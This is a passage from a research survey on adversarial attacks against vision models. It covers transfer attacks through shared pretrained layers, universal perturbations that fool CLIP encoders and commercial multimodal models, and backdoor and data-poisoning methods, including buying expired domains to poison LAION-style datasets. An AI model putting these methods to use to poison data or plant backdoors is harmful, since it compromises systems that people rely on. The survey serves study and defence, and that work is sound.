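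|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | First 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | First 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | First 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | None | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack nearly always reached the chosen class when only the last layer was new, and hardly ever did when the developer had retrained the whole network. The tasks, teachers and budgets also varied, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing layers. A second test comes closer, because it used the same flower dataset and the same budget. Wang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a VGG-16, and the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. They don't specify whether that figure is for targeted attacks, but it is far above both figures for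 the retrained ResNet-50. The teacher was different, but such a large gap probably comes mostly from the frozen layers.

Retraining every layer doesn't always help. The researchers followed a PyTorch tutorial to build two classifiers that tell ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they froze the copied layers and 87.4% when they let all the weights change. They attribute the second result to a short training run at a low learning rate, which barely changed the weights. With only two classes, any error lands in the target class, so this test was easier for the attack than the others. The result still supports Anderson's claim for light fine-tuning, while the flower result contradicts it for heavier retraining.

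Developers with little data have a good reason to keep the teacher's layers unchanged. With 50 training pictures per person, the face recogniser was 97.7% accurate when only the last layer was new, but retraining two more layers cut its accuracy to 19.1%. Products built from the fewest pictures may therefore be the most exposed.

The attacker also has to choose the right layer. Against the face recogniser, matching the target at layer 13 or above succeeded at least 88.4% of the time, but the success rate fell to 1.2% at layer 10 and below. An ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack on the teacher's output classes fooled the students less than 0.3% of the time. Copied weights therefore make a student vulnerable to a particular kind of attack, but not to every attack that works on the teacher.

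### Finding out which teacher a product uses

An attacker who doesn't know the teacher may be able to identify it. If the new last layer has weights W and constants b, its raw scores are W·T(x) + b, where T(x) is the output of the copied layers. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues computed a picture that makes T(x) almost zero. The student's scores are then close to b, whose values are nearly equal. A picture made for the wrong teacher doesn't have this effect.

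The test used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal a student's scores were. Across seven students with different teachers, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for pictures made for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for pictures made for other teachers. The test could even distinguish two releases of Inception v3. It works only on students with a single new layer, and only if the service returns all the scores.

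The researchers also followed a Google Cloud tutorial that froze all but the last layer by default. They identified the resulting model's teacher, and their attack succeeded 96.5% of the time. They did not attack any customer's model, so the result shows that developers who followed the tutorial would have made a vulnerable model, but not how many did.

### Attacking a student without knowing its classes

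*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader et al., 2020) assumes an attacker who knows which teacher the developer used but not what the student classifies. The attacker runs a picture through the teacher's original ImageNet classifier, picks one of the highest-scoring classes, and uses PGD to push the picture towards that class. This requires no target picture. Even if the ImageNet class is wrong for the picture, the perturbation changes features that the student relies on.

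The paper's student model, which used a frozen ImageNet network, misclassified 22.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack raised the error rate to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so about half of the increase could have come from adding any disturbance to the pictures. The paper calls the network a ResNet-50 in one place and a ResNet18 in another, so the attacker and student may not have shared exactly the same weights.

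This attack also aims at the teacher's output classes, yet it did far better than the Carlini and Wagner attack on the teacher. This is probably because Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary in the teacher, while PGD can use the whole perturbation budget. The larger change moves the features further, which makes the student more likely to misclassify the image.

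### Perturbations that work across CLIP encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tried to find a single universal perturbation that would fool as many CLIP encoders, and systems built on them, as possible. They used up to 64 public CLIP encoders as surrogates. At each step, their program usually picks the encoders that the current perturbation fools least, but sometimes picks ones it has used less often. It then adjusts the perturbation to fool the chosen encoders better.

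They tested the finished pattern, with a perturbation budget of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, on nine other CLIP encoders. They measured the share of the original accuracy that the pattern removed, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The average over eight datasets was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6% with a pool of 64. On the GTSRB road signs, the pattern made with the largest pool removed 89.4% of the original accuracy.

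The same pattern worsened the captions from four larger models that combine an image encoder with a language model. On one standard set of photographs, it cut BLIP2's caption score by 64.1% and OpenFlamingo's by 53.3%, but LLaVA's by only 29.6% and MiniGPT-4's by 28.6%. Huang and colleagues had left these models' encoders out of the pool, so the attack didn't depend on their exact weights.

A universal pattern that other researchers had earlier designed for ordinary image classifiers removed 50.8% of the CLIP encoders' accuracy, slightly more than Huang and colleagues' own method did with one CLIP surrogate. Much of the transfer therefore doesn't seem to require a CLIP surrogate. The gain from a larger pool of surrogates suggests that CLIP encoders share further weaknesses, perhaps because they learn in similar ways from similar web pictures. The encoders that the program chose most often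 were trained on several different datasets, but the paper doesn't measure how much those datasets overlap.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that most studies of this kind assume the target has the same image encoder as the surrogate, or a very similar one. They computed perturbations on one CLIP encoder and tested them on several open models, including LLaVA, which has a CLIP encoder, and InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoders are less similar to the surrogate. Their program finds the parts of the picture that matter most to a caption, then puts more of the perturbation there. They used a language model to judge whether the target's new caption was wrong.

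| Model under attack | Best earlier attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 39.0% |

Both attacks did best on LLaVA, which fits the idea that similar encoders share weaknesses. The three models also differ in other ways, so the gap of about 15 points only roughly measures the effect of a similar encoder. Part of the new attack's advantage may also come from a looser limit, because its budget of 8 is an average over the picture and some pixels can change by more than 8.

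To attack closed commercial models, Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP surrogates together and varied the picture at random while computing the perturbation. This stronger attack succeeded on 80.0% of pictures against GPT-4o, 81.7% against GPT-5.4 and 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are high rates for an attack that sends no trial queries. But outsiders don't know what encoders or training pictures the three models use, so the results can't show whether anything shared with CLIP made the models vulnerable.

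### The same pictures without the same weights

OpenAI trained several versions of CLIP on the same captioned pictures, including ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ResNet101, a convolutional network. The two share no weights. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports how well an attack computed on ViT-B/16 transferred to ResNet101 and to ALBEF, an image-and-text model from a different family. The models had to match pictures with captions, and the attack succeeded if the right match no longer came first.

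Against the other CLIP model, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time when the model searched for captions and 84.7% when it searched for pictures. Against ALBEF, the rates were 32.0% and 49.9%. The gap is consistent with shared training pictures leading to shared weaknesses, but ALBEF's different design and training method could also explain it. Attacks can transfer better from ALBEF to CLIP. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the best of four attacks computed on ALBEF succeeded against CLIP 57.2% of the time when CLIP searched for captions and 65.3% when CLIP searched for pictures.

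An older experiment controls the comparison better. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes, A and B, on the first half, and a third, C, with the same architecture as A, on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of new digits.

They computed the smallest perturbation that would fool each network, then made a second version by enlarging it by about two thirds, to a fixed size. The table shows how often each version fooled the other networks.

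| Computed on | Tested on | Training pictures in common | Smallest perturbation | Enlarged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | All | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | All | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | None | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | None | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | None | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | None | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | All three | Not applicable | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

With enlarged perturbations, sharing all the training pictures raised the success rate by a factor of roughly two to four. It mattered more than sharing an architecture, since A's perturbations transferred better to B, which shared only A's pictures, than to C, which shared only A's architecture. With the smallest perturbations, sharing pictures made no consistent difference, and B's perturbations fooled A slightly less often than C's did.

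Even without shared pictures, success rates were 22% to 50%, far above those for noise, so a company that collects its own pictures for the same task could still have some of the same weaknesses. However, both halves of the data came from one collection of digits, gathered and processed in the same way. Two companies' private photographs would usually differ more. The experiment also used only three small networks and one division of the data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to modern classifiers.

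### Varying how much data the attacker has in common

Szegedy's group tested only complete overlap and no overlap. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, tested several levels in between. They gave the surrogate and the target the same architecture and the same number of training images. On MNIST, for example, each model trained on 30,000 digits, taken from the same half of the dataset for complete overlap and from different halves for no overlap.

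Richards and colleagues expected attacks to succeed more often as the models shared more data. Having no data in common could reduce success considerably, but the relationship was irregular and differed between datasets. This fits poorly with Anderson's argument, which implies that more shared data should bring more shared weakness. It doesn't refute the argument, because the researchers also varied how many classes the two models had in common. On CIFAR-100, each model learned only 50 of the 100 classes.

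An attack can fail because the surrogate and the target have different classes. If the surrogate has classes for two similar breeds of dog, the easiest way to fool it may be to make it mistake one breed for the other. A target with a class for only one of them will still give the right answer. The researchers therefore hid random classes from the surrogate while computing each perturbation and averaged the results, so that no single class had too much influence. This made success more predictable and let the attacker estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

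*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) uses a fuller design with eight cases, covering every combination in which the attacker's and target's data source, architecture and class balance match or differ. To judge how much shared data matters, one would compare an attacker with the right data source but the wrong architecture to one with the right architecture but a different data source. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of the cases to software that detects faked pictures of people, keeping class balance constant.

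### Perturbations from another kind of picture

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) tested whether perturbations transfer between models with very different training data, such as from a surrogate trained on medical scans to a classifier of everyday objects. They used a generator, a network that takes any picture and adds a perturbation to it. The generator learns to lower the surrogate's score for the right class relative to the score for the unaltered picture.

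In the paper's best-known result, generators trained on paintings or comics fooled ImageNet classifiers about 99% of the time. The attacker didn't use ImageNet pictures directly, but still relied on surrogate classifiers trained on them.

A stricter test used ChexNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The table shows how often the altered pictures changed an ImageNet classifier's answer, with a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

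| Pictures used to train the generator | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| None (random noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |

All the generators beat random noise, but the one trained on X-rays beat it by only about four points on two of the three networks. The success rate of about 88% that Naseer and colleagues quote in their conclusion is for VGG-19 with a perturbation budget of 32. At that budget, random noise alone changed 61.1% of VGG-19's answers.

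Changing the surrogate gives a rough idea of how much ImageNet contributes. With the same paintings, target and budget, a generator trained against an ImageNet ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 85.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the one trained against ChexNet. But architecture can matter as much. A generator trained against an ImageNet VGG-19 fooled an ImageNet ResNet-152 only 41.0% of the time.

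Even the stricter test may involve shared training, because the original ChexNet started from ImageNet weights. ChexNet and the DenseNet-121 in the table also have the same basic architecture, yet transfer between them was the weakest of the three. If the ChexNet in this test also started from ImageNet weights, the result would be further evidence that extensive retraining can remove most of a shared weakness.

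### Measuring whether systems fail together

An attacker who knows the success rate against each product still doesn't know whether one altered object will fool several products at once. Suppose an attack fools each of two cameras on half of the objects it alters. It might never fool both cameras with the same object, or it might fool both with the same half of the objects, which is the possibility Anderson's argument is about.

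Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of joint failure. They took the term "algorithmic monoculture" from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, who applied it to organisations that all make decisions with the same algorithm, and extended it to systems that share only some of their components. If systems 1 to m each fail on some share of inputs, the measure is

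H = P(all m systems fail) / (P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system m fails))

H is the rate at which the systems all fail on the same input, divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. For example, three systems that each fail on 10% of inputs would all fail on 0.1% of them by chance. If they actually all fail on 2%, H is 20. If they always fail on the same inputs, H is 100.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data using records from German loans and the US census. They trained models for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. The models were trained either all on the same people's records or each on different people's records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally had a higher H, though in some comparisons their H was the same or lower. Average error rates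 were nearly identical in both conditions, so a company that checked only its own model's accuracy would not notice the difference.

In their test with images, the researchers trained models in three ways to spot earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs. Some models started from random weights, some kept CLIP's image encoder frozen and added a new last layer, and some fine-tuned the whole encoder. The frozen models should have had the highest H because they share the most weights. Surprisingly, the models that started from random weights had the highest H, followed by the frozen models and then the fine-tuned ones.

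Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity dataset, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it. If so, sharing a small dataset may align models' errors more than sharing a large pretrained model does. A company that adopts a popular model could then reduce one kind of shared failure while exposing itself to attacks on that model's layers.

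All these failures were ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Some joint failures happen because an input is hard, such as a photograph in which hair covers the earrings. The same ratio would work for attacks if a failure meant that a perturbation had fooled the system. To isolate the effect of shared data, a researcher would need to compare H for products with and without shared training pictures, testing them all on the same altered objects.

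### How long one attack could last

An attack that matches a teacher's internal layers depends on particular weights, so it should keep working until the developer replaces those weights in the product, even if the provider has already replaced them on its website. Switching to another teacher should stop the attack. A new release of the same teacher may also be enough, since Wang and colleagues could tell the two releases of Inception v3 apart by their responses. They did not test whether an attack image made for one release worked on students of the other.

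Old public models can also remain useful for making new attacks. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP surrogates successfully against GPT-5.4 five years after CLIP's release. But they computed fresh perturbations with a new method, so their result doesn't show how long an existing perturbation keeps working. The FTE stickers failed in the 2024 car tests after an earlier success on another car, but that isn't a reliable test of durability either, because the newer cars may never have had the same weakness.

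To test the claim directly, researchers would have to keep a set of altered pictures and try them on products released over several years. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of their universal perturbations, X-TransferBench, which other researchers could use to run that test on each new generation of models.

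## Tampering with public datasets and pretrained models

Models that share training images or weights can also share weaknesses. These are usually accidental, but someone who can alter a public dataset or a pretrained model can add one on purpose.

### Planting a trigger

Suppose a road-sign dataset has 10,000 pictures, and an attacker adds 100 pictures of stop signs with a yellow square stuck on them, labelled "speed limit". A model that ignores the square gets those 100 labels wrong, so training can lower the loss by raising the score for "speed limit" whenever the square appears. This doesn't increase the loss on the genuine pictures, because none of them contains the square. The square becomes a feature that predicts the label, like the fragile patterns Ilyas and colleagues described, except that the attacker put it there.

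Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tested this attack on MNIST digits in *BadNets*. They added copies of training digits with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label, so that a marked 3 was labelled 4, a marked 4 was labelled 5, and so on. The trained network gave the false label for more than 99% of marked digits. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

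They then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of US road signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger used in training | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
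| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12 percentage points when the bomb was the trigger. A developer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector called it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

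Eykholt's group had to compute stickers that would fool an honestly trained classifier. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any sticker, because the model has learned to respond to it. Acting as the attackers in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues trained the models themselves and sometimes changed the training settings to make the attack work. Their results therefore apply most directly to a company that downloads a finished model or pays someone else to train one.

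### Poisoning with correct labels

A person checking the altered road-sign dataset could spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack in which every label is correct. The attacker chooses a target photograph t, such as a particular fish, and wants the finished model to call it a dog. Starting from an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, the attacker looks for the picture x that minimises

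‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings the picture's last-layer values close to the fish's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the dog to a person. The attacker then puts the picture in the training set, labelled "dog". Wang and colleagues used a similar search to attack student models, but they gave the altered picture to the model after it had been trained.

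To see why this works, suppose the network represents each picture with one number. Dogs score between 0 and 3, the target fish scores 7 and all other fish score more than 7.5. A boundary at 5 separates the classes. If the attacker adds a dog picture that scores 7.1, training has to move the boundary above 7.1 to classify that picture correctly, which puts the target fish on the dogs' side. When the network uses thousands of numbers per picture, training can often find such a boundary even if the target is a fairly typical fish.

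Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of Inception v3 and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 photographs of each. They repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets, adding one poisoned picture to the training set each time, and the model misclassified every target. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

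A reviewer looking through the images won't catch this attack, because the poisoned picture looks like a dog and is labeled "dog". There is no obvious sign in the finished model either, since it makes just one extra mistake, on a photograph that the attacker hasn't altered and the developer has probably never seen.

The perfect success rate depended on the small dataset. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say an attacker can't generally expect 100% success. Still, the shop's app would be in a similar position, with 81,960 new weights and 8,000 photographs. The attacker also needs a copy of the frozen layers.

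One poisoned picture was not enough when the researchers trained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. The early layers changed until the network no longer represented the poisoned picture as similar to the target, and the boundary barely moved. The researchers had more success with about 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different original with a faint copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. With these, the network mistook a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time. The blended copy is often hard to see in a single 32 × 32 picture, but it makes the tampering easier to detect, since a reviewer who saw all 50 side by side might notice the same bird in each.

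Later researchers relaxed two of the attack's requirements. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) describes poisoned images that work on classifiers the attacker can't inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful attack of this kind on deep networks trained from random starting weights instead of from a pretrained model.

### A few hundred pictures among millions

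Models such as CLIP learn from captioned web pictures that nobody has checked individually, so an attacker doesn't need to get past a reviewer. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured how many altered pictures an attack would need. They trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a public set of about 3 million captioned pictures.

The simpler attack targeted one chosen picture. The attacker added it to the dataset several times with captions that mentioned a particular wrong class, such as "basketball". With three such image-caption pairs among 3 million, the models assigned the picture to that class, one of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. With 15 pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the rate was 20%.

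The attacker has to vary the captions. If every poisoned pair had the same caption, training could match the picture to it by changing how CLIP's text network represents that caption. With many different captions, it is easier to change how the image network represents the picture, which is what the attacker wants.

Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor by putting a 16 × 16 checkerboard patch on 300 different pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, and giving them captions that mentioned the target class. The patch covered about half a per cent of each picture. Models trained on this data gave the target label to about half of new pictures with the patch. Gu and colleagues had demonstrated their digit backdoor with marked pictures making up 10% of the training set, a share a thousand times larger.

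The number of poisoned images mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 images in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million images, the backdoor's strength stayed almost the same. They measured strength by how much the patch increased the similarity between embeddings of unrelated images. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor weakened only in datasets of more than a million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million weights never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

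Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the patch experiment in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, using the 2.3 million CC3M pictures they could still download. Poisoning 0.01% of them made a model with a ResNet-50 image network give the target label to every picture with the patch. This success rate was higher than Carlini and Terzis's, probably because Huang and colleagues wrote the captions in the same form as the phrases used to test the model, which Carlini and Terzis had avoided.

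Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that kept captions accurate by adding the patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target. With 0.07% of the data poisoned this way, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on the ResNet-50 model but only 19.0% of the time on a vision transformer. All these models classified only about 15% to 17% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so the results are only indirect evidence about the much better models in commercial use.

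### Links that lead to different pictures later

An attacker still has to get altered pictures into a dataset that other people use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that consist of links and captions, as LAION's do. Each link contains a domain name, which its owner has to keep paying to renew. If the owner stops, anyone can register the name and decide what the old links return.

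In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domain names in ten datasets and checked what the expired ones would cost. They found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or at least 40,000 pictures. Carlini and Terzis had needed only 300 pictures to plant a backdoor, although in a much smaller dataset.

The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in seven of the datasets. The number of pictures is the share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

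| Dataset | Links | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Number of pictures | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | 232,000 | At least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | 747,000 | At least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | 204,000 | At least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | 14,400 | Not reported |
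| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | 2,640 | At least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | 4,420 | At least 3 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | 192 | At least 15 |

The picture counts are approximate because the paper gives slightly different shares in its text. Older datasets generally have more expired links, but even a new one can have some. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out an attacker could already have bought control of about 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

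The attack affects only people who download the pictures after an attacker buys the domain. To find out how many people still download them, Carlini and colleagues registered six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. Their server answered every image request with "not found". In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain can change its pictures but not their captions in the dataset, so Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack to test whether changing the pictures was enough. They chose links whose captions already mentioned the target class and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. They then replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the target class 60% of the time. A similar attack made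 a filter for explicit images flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, CC3M and CC12M, now publish a checksum for each image, which lets a downloader reject files that have changed. The researchers also added an option to verify checksums in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no checksums.

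### Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

A poisoned dataset can also affect developers who never download it, if someone else trains a public model on it and the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues took a US road-sign model with a backdoor and retrained its last three layers to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean pictures. The new model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs but 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A model built from a clean US model was 72.7% and 70.2% accurate, respectively. The trigger therefore still caused extra mistakes after retraining, though the backdoor was weaker.

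Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed a backdoor that makes a student model output a class the attacker chose, even if the teacher model lacks that class. They call it a latent backdoor because it does nothing until a developer adds the class. For example, an attacker might want students of a public face model to mistake anyone wearing a certain mark for a company director whom the public model was not trained to recognise.

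The attacker collects a few photographs of the director and computes the average values, φ, that they produce at layer k of the teacher. The attacker then designs a trigger that brings other people's values close to φ, and adjusts the teacher's weights to lower

ℓ(y, T(x)) + λ·D(Tₖ(x*), φ)

The first term is the usual loss on an unaltered picture x with its correct label y. In the second, x* is the same picture with the trigger added, D measures how far its layer-k values are from φ, and λ sets the term's weight. The attacker then restores the teacher's original last layer, which has no class for the director. If a developer later freezes layers 1 to k and trains a student with a class for the director, a picture of anyone wearing the trigger produces the director's values at layer k, and the student identifies that person as the director.

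Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using a square trigger that covered 4% of the picture. In the table, "several pictures" means 3 to 50 pictures of the target.

| Student's task | Layers frozen | Success with several pictures | Success with one picture | Student's accuracy, altered teacher | Student's accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
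| US road signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces of 65 people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises of 520 people | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The face student lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, though Yao and colleagues still describe its accuracy as comparable. A developer could notice the loss only by building a second student from a clean teacher. Searching the altered teacher for a suspicious class wouldn't help, because the teacher doesn't contain the target class.

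The attack works only if the student model includes the class the attacker prepared for and the developer leaves the altered layers frozen. The attacker can encourage the developer to do so by recommending which layers to freeze in the pretrained model's instructions. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining several layers disrupted the backdoor, and it could reduce accuracy.

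Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* that a narrower kind of tampering can survive retraining of the whole network. The attacker wants a system to misclassify one particular picture, without adding anything to it. To do this, the attacker changes a small number of weights in one layer, choosing weights that strongly affect this picture's features but have little effect on the features of a reference picture from the desired class.

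One test used a tampered version of an ImageNet-trained Inception v3 to sort 3,239 skin images into three disease groups. The system gave the attacker's chosen wrong diagnosis for 98% of the targeted images. After more than 400 passes of fine-tuning, the rate levelled off at about 96%. The tampering changed the system's accuracy on other skin images by only 0.3 percentage points.

The two attacks have different requirements, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues. A latent backdoor has to work on any picture with the trigger, while Ji and colleagues' change has to work only on one known picture and close variations of it. A small fine-tuning dataset may contain nothing similar enough to correct such a narrow error. The chosen wrong answer was also easier to reach among three possible diagnoses than among 65 or 520 classes.

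Ji and colleagues also estimated how many projects an altered model might reach. Of 16,167 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, 2,220, or 13.7%, used at least one of five popular image models. The count covers public code from ten years ago, so it is a poor guide to the share of current products that use such models.

Researchers are now designing backdoors that work against developers who retrain the whole model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) criticises earlier latent backdoors for assuming frozen layers. Its attacker trains a backdoor into an image encoder and then suppresses it before publishing the weights, so that it becomes active only when a developer fine-tunes the whole model. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) targets models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It puts the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least, and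 the backdoor remained effective after fine-tuning on clean data.

Sometimes a backdoor stops working even when the developer changes none of the copied weights. Carlini and Terzis found that a trigger could work when a CLIP model matched pictures to phrases but fail when they trained a new classifier on the same model's embeddings. They could not explain the difference.

### Looking for tampering outside the laboratory

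In all these experiments, researchers attacked models they had trained or altered themselves. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they published. They had looked for one by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures. In CC3M, only one domain with more than ten pictures fitted this pattern, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

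LAION-400M was harder to check because by August 2022 about 183 million of its pictures had changed at least slightly. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. The search covered two datasets and ended in 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks or attacks on other datasets.

Tampering with a published model could also go unnoticed. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained models, and found 22 entries with no checksum. Another model's file did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspect that its author had updated the file and forgotten to change the checksum, so the mismatch is evidence of careless checking rather than of an attack.

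The closest thing to a backdoor in public data seems to have been accidental. Huang and colleagues were testing a method for finding poisoned images when they noticed similar images in CC3M with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appear 798 times and make up about 0.03% of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis needed fewer than half as many images for their backdoor.

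Huang and colleagues tested whether models had learned the pattern as a trigger by searching for a small image that would make a model associate any picture with the birthday cake. The image they found for their own CC3M model worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures, and the one they found for a published OpenCLIP model worked on 98.92%. They conclude that the dataset contains an unintentional backdoor and that the published model has learned it.

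The evidence for the published model is weaker than these percentages suggest. OpenCLIP trained it on CC12M, but the count of 798 is for CC3M, a separate dataset. A computed image can also control a model that has no backdoor, as Doan and colleagues' flowers did. A better test would run the same search for captions that appear only once. If those searches needed a much larger image to reach the same success rate, the repeated cakes would be the likely cause.

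## Making the classifier harder to fool

Small perturbations can fool a classifier even when its training data is clean and nobody has tampered with its weights. Of the many defences researchers have proposed, adversarial training, which uses perturbed pictures as training examples, has held up best under attack. It needs more computation, usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, and comes with no proof that the classifier will resist attack. A few other defences come with such a proof, but each proof covers only a narrow kind of attack.

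### One step of adversarial training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E is the average over training pictures x with labels y. In the inner problem, the attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. In the outer problem, the developer looks for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

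Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each picture to raise its loss.
3. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but using the perturbed pictures with their correct labels.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.867 for "dog", a loss of 0.14. PGD finds a perturbation that cuts the probability to 0.2 and raises the loss to 1.61. Adversarial training updates the weights to reduce the loss of 1.61, whereas ordinary training would use the loss of 0.14 and change the weights very little. The program has to compute new perturbations for the next batch because the weights have changed.

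Some developers use a different loss, such as the popular TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture for any difference between the network's predictions for the unaltered and perturbed pictures. Increasing the penalty's weight shifts emphasis from ordinary accuracy to robustness.

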